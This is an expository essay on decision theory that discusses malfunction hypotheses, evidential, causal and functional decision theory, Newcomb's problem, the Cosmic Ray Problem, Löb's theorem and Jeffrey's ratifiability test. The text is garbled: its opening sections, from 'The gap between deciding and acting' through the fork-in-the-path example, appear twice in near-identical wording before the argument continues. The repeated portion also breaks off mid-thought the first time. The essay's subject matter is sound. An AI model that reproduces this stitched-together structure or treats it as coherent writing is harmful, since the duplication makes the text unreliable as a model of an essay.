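# When an agent's action differs from its decision: malfunction hypotheses in theories of rational agency

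## The gap between deciding and acting

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and goals. Most formal treatments assume that the agent then performs the action it chose. Actual agents don't always do so. For example, a man decides to drive to the fish store instead of home. The two routes are the same for most of the way, but he misses the point where they diverge and arrives home without any fish. The psychologist Donald Norman uses this example in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) to illustrate a slip, which he defines as an action that the person performs without intending to. He examined roughly 1,000 slips.

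Going to the fish store was the man's intended decision, the action his reasoning selected. Going home was his actual decision, the action he carried out. When he looks around his driveway and concludes that habit took over at the junction, he adopts a malfunction hypothesis, meaning that he attributes the action to a fault rather than to his sound reasoning. After the fact, this is harmless and usually correct. Difficulties start when an agent uses the hypothesis while it is still deliberating. The agent may ask what would be the case if it took some action, and answer that it would take that action only if it had malfunctioned. That answer then affects its choice and can make a good action look terrible.

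### Three sources of divergence

An execution error is a fault between decision and action. The agent's reasoning is sound, but its body or hardware does something other than what it decided. A reasoning fault occurs earlier, in the process that produces the decision, for example because of damaged circuits or an inconsistent set of axioms. An agent with a reasoning fault may carry out its faulty decision exactly.

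Psychologists of human error draw nearly the same line. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, separates slips and lapses, where the actions did not go as planned, from mistakes, where they did and the plan was inadequate. A physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip. One who applies the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake. (Reason's mistakes cover more ground than reasoning faults do. He also counts the junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjusted dose, and that doctor lacks a fact, which is different from having a broken mind.)

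An agent can still rely on its own judgement after an execution error, including its judgement that an error occurred, but it may not be able to after a reasoning fault, because it would use the same faulty process to diagnose the problem. The action alone may not show which kind of fault occurred. A cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from space, could upset either the circuit that sends out the command or the circuits that weigh the options.

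An agent's action can also differ from its decision by design, without any malfunction. Under epsilon-exploration, a technique for learning agents, the agent takes a random action with a small probability, epsilon, to learn what that action leads to. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant suggest building in exploration by having the agent take a different action if it is too sure which one it will take.

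### The action with probability zero

These problems would not arise for an agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent Alexei and describe him as playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and Alexei can consider what would happen if he pressed any given button. He doesn't need to predict which one he will press, because he is not part of the game. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is another fact about that environment, and she can reason about it as she would about the weather.

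Suppose that Emmy knows her own program and its inputs, and that she follows the standard rules of probability, which give every logical truth probability 1. What her program outputs on those inputs is a matter of logic. So she gives probability 1 to the action that she will take and 0 to each of the others. Now let *A* be one of the others, and let *B* be some result that she would like to know about, such as ending up rich. The usual way to find the probability of *B* given *A* is to divide the probability of both by the probability of *A*:

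$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The expression is undefined, so Emmy gets no estimate of how well the alternative would turn out. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the same point about any deterministic agent in a deterministic environment that has a sufficiently accurate description of that environment. The problem can also arise for agents that don't know every logical truth, since they may still work out what they are about to do.

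The obvious repair is to remember the hardware. Emmy may know her program perfectly, but she cannot be perfectly sure that the machine will run it correctly, so every action keeps a little probability and the division goes through. Demski and Garrabrant reply with an agent at a fork in a path. It is confident that it almost always goes left. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. Put illustrative numbers on this: the chance of damage is one in a million, a damaged agent goes right, and a sound one never does. Then

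$$P(\text{damage} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + 0} = 1$$

Better shielding that cut the chance of damage from one in a million to one in a billion would not change the result. The result depends on how likely damage is compared with the other ways the agent might come to go right. With a one-in-a-million chance of damage and a one-in-ten-million chance of going right for a good reason, the probability of damage given a right turn would still be about 91 percent. So when the agent imagines going right, it imagines being broken, and it goes left. Demski and Garrabrant remark that if this reasoning is itself why the agent always goes left, something has gone wrong.

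Soares and Fallenstein locate the error well, I think it is fair to say better than the complaint about dividing by zero does.

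## The gap between deciding and acting

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and goals. Most formal treatments assume that the agent then performs the action it chose, but actual agents sometimes do something else. For example, a man decides to drive to the fish store instead of going home. The two routes are the same for most of the way, and he misses the point where they split and ends up at home. The psychologist Donald Norman uses this example in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) to illustrate a slip, which he defines as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 such incidents.

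The man's intended decision, the action his reasoning selected, was to go to the fish store. His actual decision, the action he carried out, was to go home. When he looks around his driveway and concludes that habit took over at the junction, he adopts a malfunction hypothesis, the hypothesis that a fault rather than his sound reasoning produced the action. After the fact, this is harmless and usually correct. It causes problems when an agent uses the hypothesis while still deliberating. The agent may ask what would be the case if it took some action, and answer that it would take that action only if something had gone wrong with it. That answer then affects its choice and can make a good action look terrible.

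### Three sources of divergence

An execution error is a fault between decision and action. The agent reasons soundly, but its body or hardware does something other than what it decided. A reasoning fault, such as damaged circuits or an inconsistent set of axioms, occurs earlier, in the process that produces the decision. An agent with a reasoning fault may carry out its flawed decision exactly.

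Psychologists of human error draw nearly the same line. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, separates slips and lapses, where the actions did not go as planned, from mistakes, where they did and the plan was inadequate. A physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip. One who applies the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake. (Reason's mistakes cover more ground than reasoning faults do. He also counts the junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjusted dose, and that doctor lacks a fact, which is different from having a damaged mind.)

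It matters a good deal to the agent whether the error was in execution or in reasoning. An agent can still rely on its own judgement after an execution error, including its judgement that an error occurred. If its reasoning was at fault, it may not be able to, because it would use the same faulty process to diagnose the problem. The action alone may not show which kind of error occurred. For example, a cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from space, could upset either the circuit that sends out the command or the circuits that weigh the options.

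An agent's action can also differ from its decision by design rather than through a malfunction. Under epsilon-exploration, a technique for learning agents, the agent takes a random action with a small probability, epsilon, to learn what it leads to. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), suggest building this in by having the agent take a different action if it is too sure about which one it will take.

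### The action with probability zero

An agent outside the world it acts on would not have these problems. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and Alexei can consider what would happen if he pressed any given button. He does not need to predict which one he will press, because he is not part of the game. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is therefore a fact about that environment, and she can reason about it as she does about other facts.

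Suppose that Emmy knows her own program and its inputs, and that she follows the standard rules of probability, which give every logical truth probability 1. What her program outputs on those inputs is a matter of logic. So she gives probability 1 to the action that she will take and 0 to each of the others. Now let *A* be one of the others, and let *B* be some result that she would like to know about, such as ending up rich. The usual way to find the probability of *B* given *A* is to divide the probability of both by the probability of *A*:

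$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The expression is undefined, so Emmy gets no estimate of how well the alternative would turn out, rather than a low one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) makes the same point about a deterministic agent with a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic environment. The problem can also arise for agents that don't know every logical truth, since they may still work out what they are about to do.

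The obvious repair is to remember the hardware. Emmy may know her program perfectly, but she cannot be perfectly sure that the machine will run it correctly, so every action keeps a little probability and the division goes through. Demski and Garrabrant reply with an agent at a fork in a path. It is confident that it almost always goes left. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. Put illustrative numbers on this: the chance of damage is one in a million, a damaged agent goes right, and a sound one never does. Then

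$$P(\text{damage} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + 0} = 1$$

Better shielding would not help, because reducing the chance of damage from one in a million to one in a billion gives the same result. The result depends on how likely damage is compared with the other ways the agent might go right. If the chance of damage were one in a million and the agent allowed a one-in-ten-million chance of going right for a good reason, the probability of damage given a right turn would still be about 91 percent. The agent therefore associates going right with being broken, and goes left. Demski and Garrabrant remark that if this reasoning is itself why the agent always goes left, it has gone wrong.

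The undefined fraction is therefore only a symptom. Soares and Fallenstein argue that conditioning on an action brings in whatever could cause the agent to take it, and that those causes are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose it.

People make equally odd predictions without harm. Someone who knows that he will pick up a $10 bill and leave a $5 one might say that he would have to be blind to do the reverse. The prediction is absurd, but it concerns the worse option, so he still takes the $10. A formal agent can make the absurd prediction about the better option instead. It then takes the worse one and never finds out that the prediction is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant raise the problem because they think it exposes a confusion about what the consequences of an action are, not because they expect intelligent machines to run into it in practice. They think the confusion persists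 even when the agent knows everything about the world and need only choose the larger pile of money.

### Three ways to imagine an action

The main decision theories differ over how an agent should imagine the actions that it compares. They share a formula. An agent should take the action *a* with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome:

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)\, U(o_j)$$

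Here each *o* is a possible outcome, and the hooked arrow means "if the agent did *a*, this outcome would follow". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats the rival theories as different ways of reading the arrow.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty otherwise, and has since gone.

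Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. With *V* for the utility that the agent receives and *Act* for its physical action, the rule is

$$EDT = \arg\max_a \; E(V \mid Act = a)$$

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence that the box is full, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both, and the EDT agent takes one. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, apparently a misprint, since they give $990,000 for the same sum a few pages on.)

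Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the action with the best expected effects, computed by setting the action from outside and leaving its causes unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* operator expresses this. It cuts the action loose from whatever normally produces it, fixes its value, and recalculates only what lies downstream:

$$CDT = \arg\max_a \; E(V \mid do(Act = a))$$

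The agent's action does not causally affect what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the chance that the box is full. The CDT agent therefore takes both.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which the agent chooses the output of its decision function that gives the best expected result, wherever that function is computed. The agent again sets a value from outside, but the value is now the output of its own decision procedure, given its beliefs *P* and its map *G* of what depends on what:

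$$FDT = \arg\max_a \; E(V \mid do(FDT(P,G) = a))$$

A good predictor has in effect computed the same function as the agent, so the prediction depends on the function's output. The FDT agent compares an expected $990,000 from taking one box with $11,000 from taking both, and takes one.

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, but they disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In its imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The EDT agent refrains because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, while CDT and FDT agents smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as badly confused and would like philosophers to drop it, but it is useful here because a hardware fault, like the lesion, is a cause of the action and not an effect of it. An EDT agent at the fork conditions on going right and concludes that it is damaged. For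 a CDT agent, the same supposition leaves the chance of damage at one in a million. If the agent is certain of its action, the EDT rule as Yudkowsky and Soares state it ignores the alternatives, so an agent certain of taking $1 over $100 takes the $1.

CDT's immunity depends on a simplified model of the agent. Its graph must represent the agent's action as a single node, whereas an accurate description of a machine would include transistors. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an agent that might overheat, and for which some actions require more computation than others. The risk of malfunction is then relevant to the agent's choice, and it is not obvious how the agent could account for that risk using a model that omits its hardware.

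FDT has a different gap, since its agent must suppose something logically impossible whenever it considers an output other than the one its deterministic function gives for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They rely on a map of the logical dependencies but can't say how an agent would construct one. Their theory does, however, represent the function's output separately from the body's movement, which is the distinction between intended and actual decision. The FDT agent can therefore model an execution error as a small chance that the movement doesn't follow the output, and count that chance against every option.

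### Löb's theorem

Reasoning faults raise a further problem, because an agent that wants to exclude them has to use its reasoning to do so. The central result comes from mathematical logic. Take a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can express statements about what it can prove. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". Löb's theorem, in symbols, is

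$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

Löb's theorem states that if a system such as Peano Arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. The logician Martin Löb found the theorem while answering Leon Henkin's 1952 question about sentences that assert their own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that everything provable in Peano Arithmetic is true of the numbers, but Peano Arithmetic can prove that a given sentence is true if provable only if it already proves the sentence.

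The proof is short and uses three facts about provability: if the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable; it can chain provable implications; and it proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly this argument.

1. Suppose that the system proves □P → P.
2. A general technique for building self-referential sentences yields a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → P. Loosely, S reads "if I am provable, then P".
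3. From S and a proof that S is provable, the system could derive P. Using the three facts, the system can show this about itself, and so it proves □S → □P.
4. Together with the supposition in step 1, this gives □S → P.
5. But that is what S amounts to. So the system proves S, hence also □S, and hence P.

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself. A consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. To see why, let P be a contradiction, written ⊥. The system is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and "not □⊥" is logically equivalent to "□⊥ → ⊥", since denying a sentence amounts to saying that it implies a falsehood. If the system proves its own consistency, it therefore proves □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem it then proves ⊥, so it is inconsistent. Readers discussing *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*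 worked through the same equivalence using 2 + 2 = 5 as the falsehood, where "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 = 5".

*New report* (2015) announces an introduction to Löb's theorem that Patrick LaVictoire wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the announcement, the theorem bears on agency because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

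### Two forms of the self-correctness assumption

An agent that sets malfunction hypotheses aside makes a self-correctness assumption, and there are two things that it might be assuming.

The first assumption is that the agent's reasoning is sound. For an agent that reasons by proof, this means accepting □P → P for every sentence P, so that whatever it can prove is true. Löb's theorem rules this out for a consistent agent. If the agent's system contained this principle about its own proofs, the principle would also apply when P is a contradiction, and the system would be inconsistent. Adopting the assumption would therefore make the agent's reasoning faulty. A consistent agent of this kind cannot rule out by proof the hypothesis that its axioms are broken. The theorem does not by itself prevent the agent from thinking its own soundness very likely, but any remaining probability belongs to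 a malfunction hypothesis. The fork in the path example shows how large a small probability can become once the agent conditions on the right action.

The second form of the assumption is that the agent will do what its reasoning selects. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent assumes this in Newcomb's problem when it reasons that if the procedure outputs one-boxing, then "my body almost surely takes one box". Either form of the assumption can fail without the other. Norman's driver reasoned soundly but drove home instead of doing what he had decided, while a machine with inconsistent axioms may still carry out all its conclusions correctly.

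Emmy relied on the second form when she ran into the division by zero. She knew her program, so she knew what it would select, but to conclude that she would actually do it, she had to assume that her body would comply. Doubting the hardware therefore looked like a way to avoid the problem. But no agent can abandon the assumption entirely. If its movements bore no relation to its conclusions, every conclusion would have the same expected utility and deliberation would be pointless.

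## A cosmic ray and a choice between $1 and $100

Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) also appeal to unreliable hardware. They respond to the example of the agent that is certain it will take $1 over $100 by saying that no agent should be so certain, since a stray cosmic ray could make it take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reply leaves the underlying fault in place, and they use the cosmic ray to build a problem that exposes the fault in an EDT agent they call Eve.

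In the Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent must take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she has to go to hospital and pay $1,000 for a check-up.

Eve may take the $1, even though this looks like an easy choice. Suppose that she almost always takes the $1, and knows it. Then whenever she takes the $100, a ray has made her do it, so she gains $100, pays $1,000 and ends up $900 worse off, which leads her to take the $1.

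Soares and Fallenstein had earlier sketched a similar case without the dollar amounts. Their agent is almost certain to take a suboptimal action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it supposes that it takes the best action, it must also suppose that the rays have compromised it and that it would pay a significant sum to be reset. The best action then looks expensive, and the agent may prefer the worse one. The rays in their case can make only the better action less attractive. Because the ray in the Cosmic Ray Problem reverses whatever the agent was going to do, it can make either bill less attractive, depending on which one she expects to choose.

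### Conditioning on the act

Let *p* be the chance of a ray and *q* Eve's credence that she will decide on the $1. Her decision is what she settles on before any ray interferes, and a ray is equally likely whatever she settles on. She can end up with the $100 by deciding on the $1 and having a ray reverse her, which has probability *qp*, or by deciding on the $100 and escaping the ray, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). So

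$$P(\text{ray} \mid \text{takes 100}) = \frac{qp}{qp + (1-q)(1-p)}$$

Eve's expected value for taking the $100 is $100 minus $1,000 times this probability. The results below assume that *p* is one in a million.

| Eve's credence that she will decide on the $100 | Chance of a ray, given that she takes the $100 | Expected value of taking the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0001% | $100.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0099% | $99.90 |
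| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99% | $90.10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.1% | $9.09 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | −$400 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 91% | −$809 |

Taking the $1 is worth within a cent of $1 in every row, so Eve switches to it once the expected hospital cost exceeds $99, the difference between the two bills. This happens when her credence in deciding on the $100 falls below about nine in a million. As at the fork in the path, making rays rarer does not remove the problem. If the chance of a ray were one in a billion, Eve would switch when her credence fell below about nine in a billion.

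Eve's probabilities are sound. A friend who knew her habits and saw her walk out with $100 should also suspect a ray. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that her experience will support these probabilities too, since she loses $900 every time she takes the $100.

The opposite habit also confirms itself. An Eve who nearly always decides on the $100 will end up with the $1 only when a ray strikes, and will then be $999 out of pocket, so she has excellent evidence that taking the $1 loses money. Suppose each Eve chooses a million times and a ray strikes each once. The one who always decides on the $1 ends up with $999,099, and the one who always decides on the $100 ends up with $99,998,901. Both have predicted their own behaviour correctly and followed the EDT rule.

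### Conditioning on the decision

Eve has been asking what to expect if she *takes* the $100. She could ask instead what to expect if she *decides* on it. With probability 1 − *p* she then gets her $100, and with probability *p* a ray gives her the $1 and a trip to hospital:

$$(1-p)\cdot 100 + p\,(1 - 1000) = 100 - 1099p$$

If she decides on the $1, a ray would give her the $100 and the trip to hospital:

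$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\,(100 - 1000) = 1 - 901p$$

Deciding on the $100 is better by 99 − 198*p* dollars, which is positive whenever *p* is below one half. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, it is better by almost $99. If *p* is above one half, a ray is more likely than not to reverse her decision, so she should decide on the $1 to get the $100.

Eve's credence *q* does not appear in either expression. The act is evidence about the ray because the ray helps to cause the act, but the decision comes before the ray and carries no information about it. So even if Eve expects to decide on the $1, she can still see that deciding on the $100 would be better.

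This comparison is still evidential reasoning, since Eve conditions on her decision and updates everything else accordingly. An evidential decision theorist could therefore adopt it. But if Eve is certain that she will decide on the $1, the fraction is undefined again, because deciding on the $100 has probability zero even though the possibility of a cosmic ray gives her a small probability of taking it.

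If the ray strikes after Eve has decided, it causes an execution error, and conditioning on the decision works. If it scrambles her deliberation so that she decides on the $100, it causes a reasoning fault, and her decision is itself a symptom of the fault. The formula for *P*(ray | takes 100) then applies with "decides on" in place of "takes". Yudkowsky and Soares's wording, that the ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, fits either reading. The reset in Soares and Fallenstein's version suggests damage to the agent's reasoning.

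### How the other theories reach the $100

A CDT agent evaluates each act by imagining that it is set from outside. Her decision and the ray both influence which bill she takes, and the ray also sends her to hospital. Setting the act this way removes both influences on it, so the chance of a ray remains *p* whichever bill she imagines taking. The $100 is worth 100 − 1,000*p* and the $1 is worth 1 − 1,000*p*. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine warning such an agent that she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her. She ignores the warning and takes the $100, which makes the warning false.

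The $99 advantage holds for every value of *p*. Even if a ray struck nine times in ten, so that an agent who tried to take the $100 would usually end up with the $1, setting the act would still favour the $100. The calculation assumes that she controls her act, but she controls only her decision. A CDT agent who sets her decision instead gets the two expressions above, including the crossover at one half.

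Setting the act can also go wrong if the agent detects rays by noticing that she holds a bill she did not choose. Suppose she expects to decide on the $1. When she sets the act to taking the $100 and leaves its causes alone, she imagines holding the wrong bill. If that alone would send her to the hospital, she will count the $1,000 cost against taking the $100, as Eve does, even if no ray has struck. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem avoids this because the agent pays only if a ray has affected her.

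An FDT agent chooses the output of her decision function, but the ray can then make her body do something else. The probability of a ray does not depend on the output, so she too values choosing the $100 at 100 − 1,099*p* and choosing the $1 at 1 − 901*p*, and she chooses the $100.

The idea of separating the output from the machine comes from an earlier theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) explains it with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone has inspected both transistor by transistor but has not done the multiplication. A reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and $1 for a similar bet that the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But she would not pay even 10 cents for a bet that wins $100 if both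 happen, since she expects the two screens to agree.

No signal passes between the calculators, and she already knows their physical state, so their common origin in a factory cannot explain her expectation. Yudkowsky therefore adds the result of the multiplication to the causal graph as a separate variable. Each screen depends on that result and on the state of its own calculator. Once she learns the result, any remaining doubt about one screen (a stray burst of radiation might have hit the calculator on Neptune, for example) is independent of her doubt about the other.

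Now suppose she knows that the answer is 669,186 and the screen on Neptune shows 669,168. She should conclude that the calculator there is faulty. But she should also say that if the answer *were* 669,168, both screens would show 669,168 and neither calculator would be faulty. Eve treats her taking the $100 like a wrong number on a faulty calculator's screen, whereas a timeless or functional decision theorist treats it like a different answer to the calculation, which both calculators would display correctly.

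In timeless decision theory, the agent represents its own decision as the output of an abstract computation and chooses the output that leads to the best expected result. The ray, like the radiation on Neptune, can then make the physical act differ from the computed answer. This representation also helps with reasoning faults, because a ray that strikes Eve's brain while she is deliberating can make her stop computing her decision function but cannot change the function's output. Eve still has to assume that her current reasoning is the function and not a corrupted version of it, and a damaged agent might assume the same.

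Yudkowsky also considers how an agent could check its predictions. His example is a gene that makes people chew gum and makes them prone to throat abscesses, which gum helps prevent. An evidential agent without the gene avoids gum because gum-chewers get more abscesses. If she could bring herself to chew it for a few months, she would get fewer abscesses than she had predicted. Eve could test her fear of the $100 in the same way. If she deliberately chose it ten times, she would almost certainly collect $1,000 and stay out of the hospital. She has only ever taken the $100 when a cosmic ray made her do so, and that experience doesn't show what happens when she chooses it.

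### Whether the check-up matters

One could object that the check-up doesn't affect which bill the agent should choose. Whichever bill she decides on, she is equally likely to end up with the other, notice, and go to hospital. The expected cost of 1,000*p* is therefore the same for both decisions and cancels, leaving a choice between $100 and $1 with a small chance of a mix-up.

The arithmetic is right, but the cost cancels only when an agent compares decisions. It does not cancel for Eve, who compares acts, because taking the $100 and taking the $1 are different evidence about the ray. The objection therefore assumes that agents should compare decisions rather than acts, which is the point that separates the other agents from Eve, and gives no reason for it.

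This is easier to see if the hospital charges $999 to a patient who ended up with the $1 and $1,000 to one who ended up with the $100. The costs no longer cancel exactly, but comparing decisions still works. Deciding on the $100 is worth 100 − 1,098*p*, and deciding on the $1 is still worth 1 − 901*p*, so deciding on the $100 is clearly better for any small *p*.

The agent also shouldn't make a habit of ignoring what a malfunction would cost. She should weight that cost by the probability of a malfunction given her decision. Suppose that only people who decided on the $100 and got the $1 instead had to pay the hospital. That would be a reason against deciding on the $100, but if the chance of a ray were one in a million, the charge would have to exceed about $99 million to outweigh the gain.

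### Whether Eve could be so sure of taking the $1

The problem affects Eve only if she is more than 99.999 percent sure that she will decide on the $1. An evidential decision theorist may say that no reasonable agent would start out that sure. If Eve starts with an open mind, at 50 percent, she takes the $100. She then expects to take it next time, so she never develops the habit of taking the $1.

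This is a fair point about the original numbers, but they can be changed. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a thousand, the check-up costs $1,000,000, and Eve's credence that she will decide on the $1 is only 52 percent. The chance of a ray is then about 0.108 percent given that she takes the $100, and about 0.092 percent given that she takes the $1. This difference makes the expected cost of the check-up about $160 higher if she takes the $100, which is more than the $99 she would gain. So she takes the $1. If she notices that she has reasoned this way, she will become surer that she will decide on the $1, which makes taking the $100 look worse still. But the expected cost of the check-up is the same for both decisions, so deciding on the $100 is still better by $98.80.

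If Eve follows the EDT rule, her reasons are the expected values given each act, and those depend on *q*. So she can't work out *q* from her reasons instead of her past behaviour, because they favour the larger bill only under some values of *q*. The rule recommends the $100 if she starts by assuming that she will take the $100, and the $1 if she starts by assuming that she will take the $1. Both assumptions are consistent with what the rule then recommends, so it gives her no way to choose between them.

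Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint about Newcomb's problem, saying that Eve's choices there depend on her prior beliefs in a way that the other agents' choices do not. They allow her more of an excuse in the smoking lesion problem because her beliefs there are false. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Eve has no such excuse in the Cosmic Ray Problem, because her belief that she takes the $100 only when a ray strikes is true as long as she acts on it.

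Setting the chance of a ray to zero does not solve her problem either. If she were certain of deciding on the $1, the division by zero would return, and an agent that assigns zero probability to its own faults can lose money to anyone who bets on them.

### The tickle defence

The best-known defence of EDT against cases like the smoking lesion appeals to self-knowledge. An agent who notices that she has the urge to smoke, the "tickle", already has whatever evidence it provides about the lesion. Going on to smoke tells her nothing more:

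$$P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{urge, smokes}) = P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{urge})$$

So she may as well smoke. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this defence. Soares and Fallenstein summarise him as claiming that, in most cases, enough self-knowledge stops an EDT agent from "managing the news". David Lewis used that phrase for choosing an action because it would be a sign of a good outcome, even though it does nothing to bring that outcome about.

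The defence works only where the evidence passes through something the agent can notice in herself, which it does not in Yudkowsky and Soares's XOR Blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter asking for it. He sends the letter only if the rumour is false and she would pay, or if it is true and she would refuse. So if she receives the letter and pays, the rumour is false; if she receives it and refuses, the rumour is true. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying does nothing about termites. She would pay even with perfect knowledge of her own mind, because the correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters and not from any urge of hers. Conditioning on her decision to pay helped with the cosmic ray,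 but it would not help here, because the letter depends on that decision too.

In the Cosmic Ray Problem, Eve can know all about her desires without learning anything about the ray. A ray that strikes after she has made up her mind gives her no tickle beforehand. What she can know is her decision, and this does tell her whether a given act would be a slip. If she knows that she has decided on the $100, then taking the $100 is no evidence of a ray at all, and taking the $1 would prove that one had struck. If she knows that she has decided on the $1, it is the other way round:

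$$P(\text{ray} \mid \text{decides on 1, takes 100}) = 1$$

This kind of self-knowledge comes too late to help. An Eve who has decided on the $1 is now certain, rather than fairly confident, that taking the $100 would cost her $900 overall, so she is even happier with her decision. An Eve who has decided on the $100 is equally happy with hers. Both decisions would also pass the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's test, which requires that an action still look best on the supposition that one has finally decided on it.

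## Jeffrey's test of a decision and the slip between choice and performance

Jeffrey devised his test, ratifiability, to repair evidential decision theory, a version of which he had set out in 1965. He presented the test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He reasoned that deciding gives an agent new information, which may count against the decision. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone about to open a black box. As she reaches for it, she is almost certain that it holds $2 and that the white box beside it holds $1,000,000. She knows that her choice does not affect the contents of either box, yet she opens the black one. Her decision would fail Jeffrey's test, which he summed up in a slogan quoted in Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986): "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

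### How the test works

To find out whether an action *a* passes, the agent does the following.

1. She supposes that she has finally decided on *a*.
2. She updates her other beliefs on that supposition, including her beliefs about what anyone has predicted.
3. She works out the expected utility of performing *a*.
4. Still supposing that she decided on *a*, she works out the expected utility of performing each alternative instead.
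5. If no alternative does better, deciding on *a* is ratifiable.

She then repeats the procedure for her other actions. In symbols, with *Dec* for her final decision and *Act* for what she does, *a* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *b*,

$$E(V \mid Dec = a,\, Act = a) \;\geq\; E(V \mid Dec = a,\, Act = b)$$

The right-hand side describes an agent who has decided on one thing and does another. Changing her mind doesn't count, because we suppose that her decision was final. Sobel repeats Jeffrey's examples of a prisoner who may confess to a crime. A stroke could prevent him from carrying out a decision to confess, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal (known as a truth drug) could make him confess after he had decided to keep quiet. Both are execution errors, so an agent who applies Jeffrey's test must evaluate her alternatives by imagining that she malfunctions.

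In Newcomb's problem, the test reverses ordinary EDT's recommendation. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, the opaque box is 99 percent likely to be full if the agent has decided to take one box, and 1 percent likely if she has decided to take both. If a slip gives her no further evidence about the prediction, the expected values are as follows.

| Supposed final decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
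|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who has decided on one box would gain $1,000 if she slipped and took both, while an agent who has decided on both would lose $1,000 if she slipped and took only one.

Whether this is an improvement depends on who is right about Newcomb's problem. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supports two-boxing by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. One-boxers tend to end up richer, but business-class passengers also tend to be richer than economy passengers, and buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the prediction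 depends on the agent's decision in a way that a traveller's wealth doesn't depend on her ticket. They also point out that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to one-boxing if she could do so before the predictor made the prediction. On their view, Jeffrey's test corrects EDT in the smoking lesion problem but loses the agent about $979,000 in Newcomb's problem.

### When the slip carries information

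The table assumes that the prediction tracks the agent's decision and has nothing to do with any slip that follows:

$$P(\text{full} \mid Dec = a,\, Act = b) = P(\text{full} \mid Dec = a)$$

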